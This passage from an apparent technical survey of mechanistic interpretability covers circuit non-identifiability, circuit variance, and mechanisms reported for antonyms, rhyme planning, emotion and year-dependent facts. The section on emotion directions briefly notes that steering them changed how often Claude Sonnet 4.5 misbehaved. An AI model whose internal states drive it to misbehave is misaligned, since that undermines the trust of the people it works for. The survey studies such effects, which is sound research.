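The network adds up A − B + C + D and answers "true" if the total is above 0.5.

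| Inputs | A | B | C | D | Total, all units | Total, A and B only | Total, C and D only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit {A, B} gives the right answer for every input when C and D are set to zero, and {C, D} does the same when A and B are set to zero. The two circuits share no hidden units and use different algorithms. {A, B} detects whether at least one input is true and then rules out the case where both are, while {C, D} detects each of the two cases in which XOR is true separately. Each circuit fails if either of its units is removed, so both are minimal as well as faithful, and these criteria can't be used to choose between them.

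A completeness test can show that a circuit leaves out a second route to the same behaviour. For example, a network might compute XOR in two ways at once, through units A and B and through units C and D. Ablating A and B disables the circuit {A, B}, but the full network still works through C and D, so {A, B} is incomplete. {C, D} is incomplete for the same reason, and only the full set of four units passes the test. Testing completeness exhaustively is impractical in a language model, so researchers could easily miss a second route.

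### Counting every explanation in a small network

Méloux and colleagues looked for different circuits that explain the same behaviour in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then ran every possible subgraph as if it were a separate network. They found 85 subgraphs that made no errors.

They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A neuron's activation can take many values but a gate has only two, so the interpretation depends on which activations the researcher counts as true. A neuron that outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four pairs of inputs acts as OR if every value above 0 counts as true, and as AND if only 2 does. An interpretation was valid only if the gates also fitted together from layer to layer. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each.

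The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They accepted a match only if the algorithm correctly predicted the result of every interchange intervention. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm. This is a more serious problem than the 85 circuits because both algorithms passed this stricter test.

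The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline stopped at about four gates. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

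Some of these counts overstate the disagreement. The search for circuits tested only whether a subgraph gave the right output, so it counted a working circuit again each time an unnecessary neuron could be added without changing that output. In the four-unit example, six sets of units compute XOR, but only {A, B} and {C, D} contain no unnecessary units. A completeness test would also have ruled out some of the 85 circuits. The rival algorithms would remain even after both corrections.

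Méloux and colleagues conclude that current criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, and that preferring the smallest circuit does not solve this problem. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a network could accept several explanations, but one who wants to know how it actually works would need stricter criteria, such as a requirement to account for the parts left out of the circuit. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from the small networks they studied, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

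### How much circuits vary in language models

Researchers can repeat a circuit search and compare the results, although they cannot list every circuit in a language model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with EAP-IG, a gradient-based search method. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, choosing a later year and making a verb agree with its subject.

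The researchers compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. When they repeated the search 100 times on random resamples of the same prompts, the index averaged 0.561. At that average, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. The circuits' answers also differed from the full model's 44% of the time. Circuits were more alike when the researchers generated new prompts (0.790) or paraphrased the old ones (0.799), although they did not paraphrase the prompts for the agreement task.

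Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of each edge varied across prompts, with a standard deviation that was often about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The circuit found also depended on the choice of settings. On the year task in the instruction-trained Llama model, one combination of settings produced a circuit of 28 edges and another produced a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three edges, but their outputs differed from the model's about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts.

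The year circuits are the clearest evidence in these experiments that different subgraphs can do equally well. The same model's circuits for the other two tasks are much weaker evidence, because they disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts and so fail to explain its behaviour, let alone offer rival explanations of it. Méloux and colleagues also say that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it, since better estimates or more data might remove some of the variation. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index under resampling is above 0.8.

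*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes variation caused by resampling from variation caused by rephrasing. It introduces a search method, CEAP, that substantially reduces the variation from resampling. According to the paper, rephrasing changes the results because prompts built on different templates tend to activate different circuits in the model. If so, a better search would not produce a single circuit for a task that people can phrase in many ways, such as one involving time scale.

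### Many circuits and one mechanism

Makou and colleagues propose that different circuits are often interchangeable samples of one underlying mechanism. In their main task, copying, each prompt gives five words, then a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a mixed condition. They ran ACDC, a search that prunes edges, three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

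In models above 70 million parameters, each circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band. Removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero. The circuits nevertheless had quite different edges:

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Transfer of band-specific edges | Accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
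| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% | 14% |

For the transfer column, Makou and colleagues added the edges that appeared in only one condition to the shared edges and measured how much accuracy improved. In Pythia-1.4B, these edges helped the other conditions 97% as much as their own. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

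Makou and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy. If several routes can produce the same behaviour, a search that prunes one edge at a time has to keep one of them, and small differences in the data determine which one. In the XOR network, for example, a search that tries to remove A first will end with {C, D}, and one that tries to remove C first will end with {A, B}.

But the XOR network also shows that transfer does not establish a single mechanism. {A, B} and {C, D} both work on every input, so each would transfer perfectly to the other's test data, even though their algorithms differ. To check that their method can detect separate mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Circuits for one rule gave no benefit on the other. But the two rules require different answers,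 so the check did not cover different algorithms that give the same answer.

A second test has a similar weakness. The researchers copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. Models with more than 70 million parameters then gave the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. This result is for the layer where copying worked best, which was near the end of each model. By then the residual stream may already contain the answer, in which case copying it would work no matter how the model had computed it.

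The best evidence for a single mechanism is that the shared edges include the pairing of previous-token heads with induction heads, which researchers already understand. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the induction attention pattern belonged to the shared core. The proposal therefore succeeds for copying, where Makou and colleagues themselves say there is only one mechanism to find, but it doesn't resolve the problem of rival algorithms in the XOR networks.

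The circuits were not fully interchangeable, either. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, but those from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. When they repeated the main analyses on subject-verb agreement, most models did not show the gap, and band-specific edges again transferred well (94% to 99%).

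A researcher who searched for circuits separately on sentences about minutes and sentences about decades would probably find different edges. This would be weak evidence that the model handles short and long durations separately, unless each circuit also failed on the sentences used to find the other.

### The same algorithm in different heads

Different components can also carry out the same algorithm at different points in training. Tigges and colleagues tracked Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training, and found that performance on the tasks stayed steady while individual heads changed roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, lost that role late in training, just as head 11.0 took it up.

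To test whether the algorithm for identifying indirect objects had changed, they identified the heads in each role again at every checkpoint they examined and used path patching to measure how much of each step ran through those heads. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly favour the right name or suppress the wrong one. The scores did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. Models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results, although the 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate-token heads. Pythia-70M did not learn the task.

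This is good evidence that an algorithm can persist even when different heads come to carry it out. But the scores measured only the steps of the known algorithm, so they don't rule out a second method that the researchers weren't looking for. Tigges and colleagues also caution that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

What counts as the same circuit therefore depends on what is being compared. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which a finding might carry over from one model to another:

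- **Function:** components in both models do the same job.
- **Position:** they occur at a similar depth.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Relations:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they correspond to similar regions or structures in the models' weights.

Trott compared the position and development of heads that attend to the previous token across nine training runs of each of four Pythia model sizes. The runs for each size differed only in their random starting point. Strong previous-token attention emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. The heads' positions varied considerably more than this timing, so whether two runs contain "the same head" can depend on which of these properties is compared. Trott measured where the heads attended but not what they contributed to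 the output, so the results do not show that the heads had the same function.

### Circuits for single prompts

If different phrasings use different circuits, a researcher could explain each prompt separately instead of looking for one circuit per task. Wu and Barez (2026) do this in *Query Circuits* for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges. They write nine paraphrases of a question, use EAP-IG to build a circuit from each version, and keep the circuit that best reproduces the model's behaviour on the original question. Their score is 1 if the circuit matches the model exactly and falls equally whether the circuit does better or worse than the model.

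On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, circuits with 1.3% of the model's edges scored about 0.6 on average. Circuits built from the original question alone needed about 52% of the edges to do as well. Picking the best of ten circuits is partly luck, and Wu and Barez acknowledge this by comparing it to finding a winning lottery ticket. They checked for a common mechanism on one indirect object prompt in GPT-2 small. Each circuit had 500 edges, and 66 edges appeared in every circuit, including a circuit built from 1,000 prompts. That overlap is far more than chance would produce, but most of each circuit's edges were not shared by all the others.

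Different circuits can explain a model's behaviour even on a single prompt. A circuit found for one prompt could help explain why a model gave a particular answer about retirement, but a claim about time scale in general would have to be based on what such circuits share across many prompts.

### Circuits with proofs

Another response is to set stricter standards for circuits. Hadad and colleagues use neural-network verification software to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full model's across a continuous range of inputs, instead of only on the examples tested. They can also prove that this holds when the activations outside the circuit take any values the network could produce within a given range of inputs.

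This second guarantee would single out one circuit in the XOR example. If C took its value from the input (1, 0) while the circuit {A, B} ran on (0, 0), the total would be 1 and the answer would be wrong. {C, D} fails in the same way if A takes its value from (1, 0). Only the full set of four units passes, as it did in the completeness test. Proving that a circuit is as small as possible would not have helped, because {A, B} and {C, D} are the same size.

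Hadad and colleagues tested their method on small image classifiers, where the circuits contained on average 5 to 66 neurons or filters. Circuits from an ordinary search, which tested sample inputs, held up across the whole range of inputs in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The proven circuits held up in 100% of cases and were only slightly larger. Finding a proven circuit took 3 to 50 minutes on average, while the ordinary search took less than a second. Verification tools are still too limited to provide such proofs for circuits in large language models.

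### What could be identifiable about time scale

A circuit for time scale could be identifiable as a set of components, an algorithm, or a causal variable, meaning a value inside the model that affects its answers the way time scale should.

Researchers are least likely to agree on the components. Repeated searches on simple tasks already return different edges, and a concept that people can express in many ways would add to the variation. Researchers might still agree on a stable core within one model, but they could not expect to find heads with the same numbers in another model, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary.

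Agreement on the algorithm is more realistic, but only if researchers name the alternatives and find an experiment that distinguishes them. For example, a model might estimate how long each activity takes, or it might only label activities as short-term or long-term. Both algorithms would separate lunch from retirement. To distinguish them, researchers could ask the model whether boiling an egg takes more than an hour, and replace its internal value for the egg with its value for watching a film. The answer should change if the model estimates durations, but not if it only labels activities, because both activities are short-term.

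A causal variable is the most attainable of the three, because different components could write the same value into the residual stream and different tasks could use it. Researchers could then agree that a model represents time scale without agreeing on which heads produce it. Success on one task is not enough, since Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect matches in their XOR network, which means the wrong neurons can pass the test. Using the same variable to predict answers in several unrelated tasks would be much better evidence, because a false match would have to succeed in all of them.

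## Circuits reported for size, planning and emotion

Researchers have reported internal mechanisms for three other abstract properties: the size a word conveys, the planned ending of a line of verse, and the emotion a reply expresses. The type of evidence differs for each. Researchers have partly traced a circuit for size. For planning, they have found a location that causally affects the line's ending in some models, though other models seem to lack one. For emotion, they have mainly found directions that change the output.

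### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. One set of prompts asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs had much the same structure, with three main groups of features:

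| Group | Where it is active | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Operand | Early layers, on "small", "petit" or "小" | The word's meaning as a size |
| Operation | Middle layers, at the end of the prompt | That the answer should be an opposite |
| Language | First few layers, at the end of the prompt | The language of the text |

The operand and operation groups lead to "say large" features that are active in all three languages, and the language group determines which word the model produces. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs.

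Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by swapping one group of features at a time in the original model. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt. Replacing the size features with temperature features from "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", again in the original prompt's language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

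Each swap changed only one part of the answer, as the account predicts, but the synonym swap required unnaturally strong activation. It began to work when the synonym features were set to about four times their usual level, and Lindsey and colleagues used six times. They give no success rate over many adjectives and describe their examples as existence proofs, chosen from the successful cases.

The attribution graphs also omit the central step, in which "small" becomes "large". The antonym features seem to cause this change by altering where attention heads attend, but the graphs hold attention fixed. A blog post, *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, identifies heads in several other models that map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south". Similar heads might contribute to the missing step, but the post examines what heads output rather than where they attend.

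Even a complete version of this circuit would handle size only as part of a word's meaning. A model can produce "large" as the opposite of "small" without comparing the sizes of a mouse and a house. The equivalent circuit for time would produce "long" as the opposite of "brief", and might play no part in comparing how long lunch and retirement last.

### Feature overlap across languages

Lindsey and colleagues tested how often languages share features by comparing paragraphs on many topics with their translations. They used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between active features, with unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different alphabets.

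Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, a set of informal notes from Anthropic, revisited the result and found that the overlap grows with the length of the text. This could be an artefact. Suppose a feature unrelated to meaning has probability *q* of activating somewhere in a text, independently in each language. For features like this, the expected overlap is roughly

$$\frac{q^2}{2q - q^2} = \frac{q}{2 - q}$$

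If a longer text raises *q* from 0.1 to 0.5, the overlap rises from about 5% to 33%, even though the texts share no more meaning. Alternatively, the overlap may rise because the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads, and this representation is similar in both languages.

To decide between these explanations, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, which are about equally long on average. The last sentences shared more features than the first in matching paragraphs, but fewer in unrelated ones. If features that track position in the text had caused the increase, the overlap should have risen in unrelated paragraphs too. The results therefore favour the fuller representation as the explanation, but they also mean that overlap scores are only comparable between texts of similar length.

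Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, provide separate support from models they trained on different mixtures of languages. These models also used very similar features across languages and turned them into language-specific output in later layers. The same structure appeared even when the training data contained no English.

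Translation would be a useful control when testing for features that represent time scale. A feature that responds to "I will plan for retirement" in English, French and Chinese can't be responding only to the English word "retirement", though it might still represent the topic of retirement rather than a span of decades.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline, before the second line began. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated these rhyme-word features, which in turn promoted "rabbit" as the last word of the second line. This suggests that the model planned the rhyme in advance instead of choosing it only when it reached the last word.

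The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green", trying each token position in turn. The change affected the final word only when they made it at the newline. The "rabbit" features also influenced the words between the newline and the final word, by promoting features that precede comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording so that the line could end naturally in "habit".

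In a random sample of 25 poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the chosen word 70% of the time. This is good evidence that activity at the newline affects the rhyme in this model. It is weaker evidence that the model normally plans its rhymes, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

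### Looking for the plan in open models

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to verify the result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, two small open-weight models. In one prompt, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth stopped just before its last word. Jacopin suppressed the features for the "-out" rhyme and added one for "around" at each position. Intervening at any position but the last left the probability of "around" near 0.00000005, while intervening at the last raised it to 0.457. Across 136 combinations of prompt and rhyme in Gemma, the effect was largest at the last position 70% of the time.

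Jacopin first presented this as a replication, but narrowed the claim in a July 2026 revision. The intervention worked at the end of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, and later experiments found that the same intervention at the newline had no effect on the rhyme. The experiments therefore replicated only the finding that the intervention works at a single position. Changing a word just before the model produces it does not show that the model chose the word in advance.

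*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested the newline more thoroughly in small open models. Interventions at the newline did not redirect the rhyme across 444 pairs of rhymes and 8,640 completed lines. They almost completely determined the next word, but lost their influence before the line ended. The end of the prompt was also the most effective place to add any direction, so the peak there is little evidence about rhyme features in particular.

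Jacopin also reports six methods that never produced the target rhyme in Gemma 2 2B:

- adding the features with the strongest activations
- adding the features whose output best matched the target word
- combining those two criteria
- holding the features chosen this way at a fixed value across several layers
- adding the average difference between prompts with different rhymes
- patching in the residual stream from a prompt with the target rhyme

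A steering vector made in a similar way from prompts about France and Germany did work, changing "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39.3%. Jacopin concluded that these six methods cannot detect rhyme choices and that, of the methods tested, only features selected by rhyme group could reveal them. This may not be true of other models, since Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, changed rhymes in larger models with steering vectors made from contrasting prompts.

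Maar and colleagues also found a difference between two models of similar size. In Gemma 2 9B, a sparse autoencoder feature for words that rhyme with "night" was active on the last word of the first line and the newline after it, but not on the newline after the second line, where no further rhyme was needed. The corresponding feature in Llama 3.1 8B was active on the rhyming words but not on the newline, and steering at the newline did not change that model's rhymes.

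*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied forward and backward planning in the Qwen3 models. In forward planning, an early representation influences the later rhyme, while in backward planning it also shapes the words leading up to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen took rhyme features from another couplet and multiplied their activations by seven. This changed the rhyme in the models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, with moderate accuracy for perfect rhymes and better accuracy for looser ones. They found no strong backward planning.

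| Model | Early influence on the rhyme | Influence on the words before it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, at the newline | Yes |
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | Yes, from rhyme features in the first line | Little |
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes, at the last word and the newline | Not established |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not at the newline | Not established |
| Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Not at the newline | Not at the newline |

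Planning seems to become more common in larger models, but size can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B differ despite being similar in size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) defines two terms that help compare such results. A position has a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can decode the later rhyme there much better than elsewhere. It is a "causally active planning site" only if patching in the activation from a run with another rhyme redirects the output towards that rhyme.

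### When a model plans and when it improvises

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard for Gemma-2-2B in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They count a sparse autoencoder feature as a planning feature if it meets two criteria. First, the future word must be among the tokens that the feature most strongly promotes. Second, suppressing the feature early must change the next token, change at least one token between it and the future word, and remove the future word from the output. If the feature matters only just before the word appears, they classify the model as improvising.

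The model completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both criteria. The researchers then examined the roughly 26,000 features that accounted for most of the prediction of "habit". Some responded to sounds such as "et" and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab". These cues affected the choice only at the last word. The first criterion could miss a plan stored as a rhyming sound rather than a particular word, but the newline experiments on the same model also suggest improvisation.

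The same model did appear to plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs of values by the second item in each pair, which in Python requires the number 1 near the end of the line. A feature that promotes "1" was active well before that point, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote the "1" and failed the task. In another task, the earliest planning feature for a "2" in a formula was in layer 0, on the word "find" in the instructions. That case is less convincing, because the model has done very little computation by then and suppressing such an early feature could disrupt many things besides a plan.

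The model planned on some tasks but improvised on similar ones, and sometimes switched between the two from one token to the next. The base version of Gemma-2-2B reliably solved the tasks that involved improvising but did worse on those that involved planning. A model may therefore have a mechanism for an abstract property but use it only on some prompts, so a time-scale circuit that works on one set of sentences might be inactive on another.

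### Emotion as a direction

*Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the study found representations of broad emotion concepts that apply across many contexts. Their main axes of variation roughly correspond to how pleasant and how intense an emotion is. The model also represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. Steering with these representations changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved. The steering results support the claim that emotion directions affect behaviour, but they do not identify the components that compute those directions.

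Steering also works in much smaller models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine models, and the target emotion's activation moved in the expected direction in all of them. For happiness, the increase ranged from 16 in Llama-3.2 3B to 7,591 in Gemma-3 1B, under similar steering strengths. The paper attributes much of this range to differences in how closely each model's activations align with one another, so the larger number does not mean that Gemma has a stronger representation of happiness.

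A large effect on activations does not always produce sensible text, either. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who did not know the steering direction agreed that steering between joy and anger shifted the tone as intended. Steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced garbled profanity.

### An emotion circuit

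Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, report circuits for six emotions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used 480 descriptions of everyday events that contained no emotion words, and found the circuits in four steps:

1. They told the model to reply in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. For each layer, they subtracted the average activation across all six emotions from the average for each one, which gave six emotion directions.
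2. They ranked MLP neurons by how much each writes along an emotion's direction, and attention heads by how much the direction weakens when the head's output is set to zero.
3. They measured how much each attention or MLP layer influences the emotion direction at the end of the model.
4. They selected 560 neurons and heads for each emotion, taking more from the influential layers.

The researchers then removed the instruction and added an emotion's average activation difference to the selected components. They compared this method with plain instructions and ordinary steering, testing all three on new events and using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each reply expressed the right emotion. They repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the addition twice as strong.

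| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to express the emotion | 99.0% | 91.7% |
| Steering with emotion directions | 91.2% | 32.5% |
| Adding the emotion to selected components | 99.7% | 66.2% |

Selecting components worked better than ordinary steering in both models. But in Qwen the method did much worse than a simple instruction, and its success rate ranged from 18% for anger to 100% for disgust.

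The ablation results are clear for neurons and much weaker for heads. In Qwen, removing 128 selected neurons per layer lowered the emotion score (the strength of the emotion direction, summed over layers) by 549 to 674, compared with 10 for random neurons. Removing one selected head per layer lowered it by 62 to 153, but removing one random head per layer lowered it by 129, more than the selected heads did for five of the six emotions. Removing eight selected heads per layer lowered it by 434 to 562, compared with 323 for random heads.

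The large effect for neurons is partly due to the test's design. Wang and colleagues selected neurons that write along the emotion direction, then measured the loss along that same direction. The result shows which neurons contribute to the direction, but not whether the model would stop expressing the emotion without them.

The "circuit" that Wang and colleagues report is therefore a set of locations from which they can control emotional expression. They did not run the selected components with the rest of the model ablated, so the circuit's faithfulness is unknown. They also did not trace how one component's output affects the next. The antonym graph comes closer to a traced circuit, though it covers far fewer prompts.

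Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, objects that studies claiming to find emotion circuits use explicit keywords to signal the emotion, so the circuits may detect a word such as "devastated" rather than emotional meaning. The event descriptions in *Do LLMs "Feel"?* avoid such words, but the instructions used to find the directions name each emotion. The final test omitted those instructions, so the selected components can produce emotional language without a keyword. This result is only weak evidence about whether they also recognise the emotion an event implies. Similarly, a circuit that makes a model write about decades might not be the one that infers decades from "I will raise a child".

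*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) describes a stronger control for ablating directions. It compares removing an emotion subspace with removing random seven-dimensional subspaces, and adjusts how strongly it removes the emotion subspace on each example to match a measured target. Only the extra loss of accuracy counts as evidence that the emotion subspace matters. The same comparison would help show whether a time-scale direction does more than any other direction of similar influence.

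### Features instead of heads

A circuit made of features is easier to read than one made of heads, because a label such as "say large" suggests what a component does. Features can also reveal that a model reuses a calculation in unrelated contexts. Lindsey and colleagues found one that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It was active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical observation that began at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes, and when the model worked out the year in a journal citation from the volume number. Replacing it with a feature for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The feature helps with a calculation about duration, but it represents the digits rather than the length of time.

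This readability depends partly on the researchers' choices. Lindsey and colleagues grouped related features by hand, and each of their graphs explains one prompt. To show that a circuit is general, they had to look for the same features in other graphs or test them on other prompts. They warn that this can make a circuit look less general than it is, because a transcoder may split one concept into several features that are active in different contexts.

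The available features also depend on the size and training of the dictionary. Jacopin used two transcoders for the same model, Gemma 2 2B. The one with about 426,000 features had features for 35 groups of rhyming words, while the one with about 2.5 million had features for individual words. A researcher using the smaller transcoder could describe a circuit only in terms of rhyme groups.

A transcoder may have no feature for some concepts. Jacopin searched the larger transcoder for features specific to types of code and to cooking and found none, although both subjects appear in the model's training data. A search for time-scale features could fail for the same reason, so finding none would be weak evidence that the model does not represent time scale. Patching and probing don't depend on a dictionary of features and could still detect the property.

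## Attention heads that recall facts tied to a year

Many facts are true only for a time. David Beckham played for Manchester United in 1999 and for Real Madrid in 2004, so a model that completes a sentence about his team has to take the year into account. Yein Park and colleagues report in *Does Time Have Its Place?* that a few attention heads, which they call Temporal Heads, specialise in such facts.

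### Circuits for dated and undated facts

The dated prompts follow the pattern "In 1999, [X] was a member of sports team". Park and colleagues built circuits for the teams of two footballers, the presidents of two countries, the chief executives of two companies and the defence budgets of two countries, each in 1999, 2004 and 2009. For comparison, they built circuits for four kinds of fact that don't change: what category an object belongs to, what colour a fruit is inside, how many sides a shape has, and what number a Roman numeral stands for.

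They searched with EAP-IG. For each dated fact, the corrupted version used the same subject but the right answer for a different year, so the search should favour edges that distinguish between years. They define the score of edge *e* for year *T* as

$$S(e, T) = \log p_G(o_T \mid s, r, T) - \log p_{G \setminus e}(o_T \mid s, r, T)$$

Here *s* is the subject, *r* is the relation (such as team membership), and $o_T$ is the right answer for that year. *G* is the full model, and *G* ∖ *e* is the model without edge *e*. They kept edges that scored above 0.1.

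In Llama-2-7b-chat, the dated circuits averaged 42 components and 87 edges, and the undated ones averaged 54 components and 110 edges. Most of the MLP layers appeared in both kinds. Two heads, a15.h0 (layer 15, head 0) and a18.h3, appeared in almost all the dated circuits and in none of the undated ones. In the same comparison, a17.h15 stood out in Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and a10.h13 in Phi-3-mini. All three models have 32 layers, so the heads are between about a third and just over halfway through the network. Park and colleagues also found two candidates in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a18.h15 and a23.h26, although their search software did not fully support that model.

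The comparison between dated and undated facts is uneven because an undated fact has no year to swap. Its corrupted prompt has to differ in some other way, which changes which heads the search can find. The fruit prompts, for example, begin with "On the inside". If the corrupted prompt changes the fruit but keeps this phrase, the search will miss a head that carries the phrase to the end of the sentence. The same head might carry "In 1999" in a dated prompt and appear to handle only time.

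The circuits are also not very faithful. Park and colleagues use a score from 0 to 100. If the model's logit difference is *B*, the circuit's is *P*, and both are positive with *P* below *B*, the score is

$$100\, e^{-(B - P)/B}$$

A circuit that keeps half of the logit difference scores 61, and one that keeps almost none of it still scores about 37. The circuits for facts tied to a year averaged 54.6 in Llama-2, 41.4 in Qwen1.5 and 66.9 in Phi-3, which means they kept about 39%, 12% and 60% of the difference. These scores are for the larger subgraphs before the final pruning, so the smaller circuits may do worse. The search is therefore better evidence that the heads are worth testing than that they belong to a working circuit.

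### What happens without the heads

Park and colleagues next set the heads' outputs to zero. For each dated question, they measured the probability of the right answer among all the candidates from the period, such as everyone who was president of South Korea between 1999 and 2009. They tested general knowledge with TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and scored the answers with F1, which measures how closely the words in an answer match those in the correct one.

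| Model | Heads removed | Dated facts | Undated facts | TriviaQA (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | a15.h0, a18.h3 | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | a17.h15 | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | a10.h13 | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% | 46.8 → 46.2 |

Recall of dated facts declined more than anything else in all three models, but most of it remained. The relative loss was about 14% in Llama-2, 12% in Qwen1.5 and 27% in Phi-3.

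The losses also differed widely between subjects. Nearly all of Phi-3's loss came from defence budgets, where the probability of the right answer fell from 73.7% to 11.5%. Across the other six categories, its average fell only from 29.1% to 28.4%. About half of Llama-2's loss came from questions about the most popular film in a given country and year, where the probability fell from 23.1% to 9.4%. It fell from 80.7% to 75.6% on presidents, and from 41.9% to 40.0% on sports teams. Llama-2 scored only 10% to 14% on defence budgets, GDP and inflation before the ablation. Guessing among 11 years would give about 9%, so there was little for the ablation to remove.

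Park and colleagues do not compare these losses with the effect of removing other heads from the same layers. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), a study of why models trust outdated documents, includes such a control. It selected heads on 10 examples and tested them on 10 new ones. Eight of ten heads still had a significant effect in a Qwen model, but only seven of fifteen did in a Llama model. The selected groups of heads shifted the model's preference between answers by 1.05 to 3.18 logits, while matched control groups shifted it by at most 0.04.

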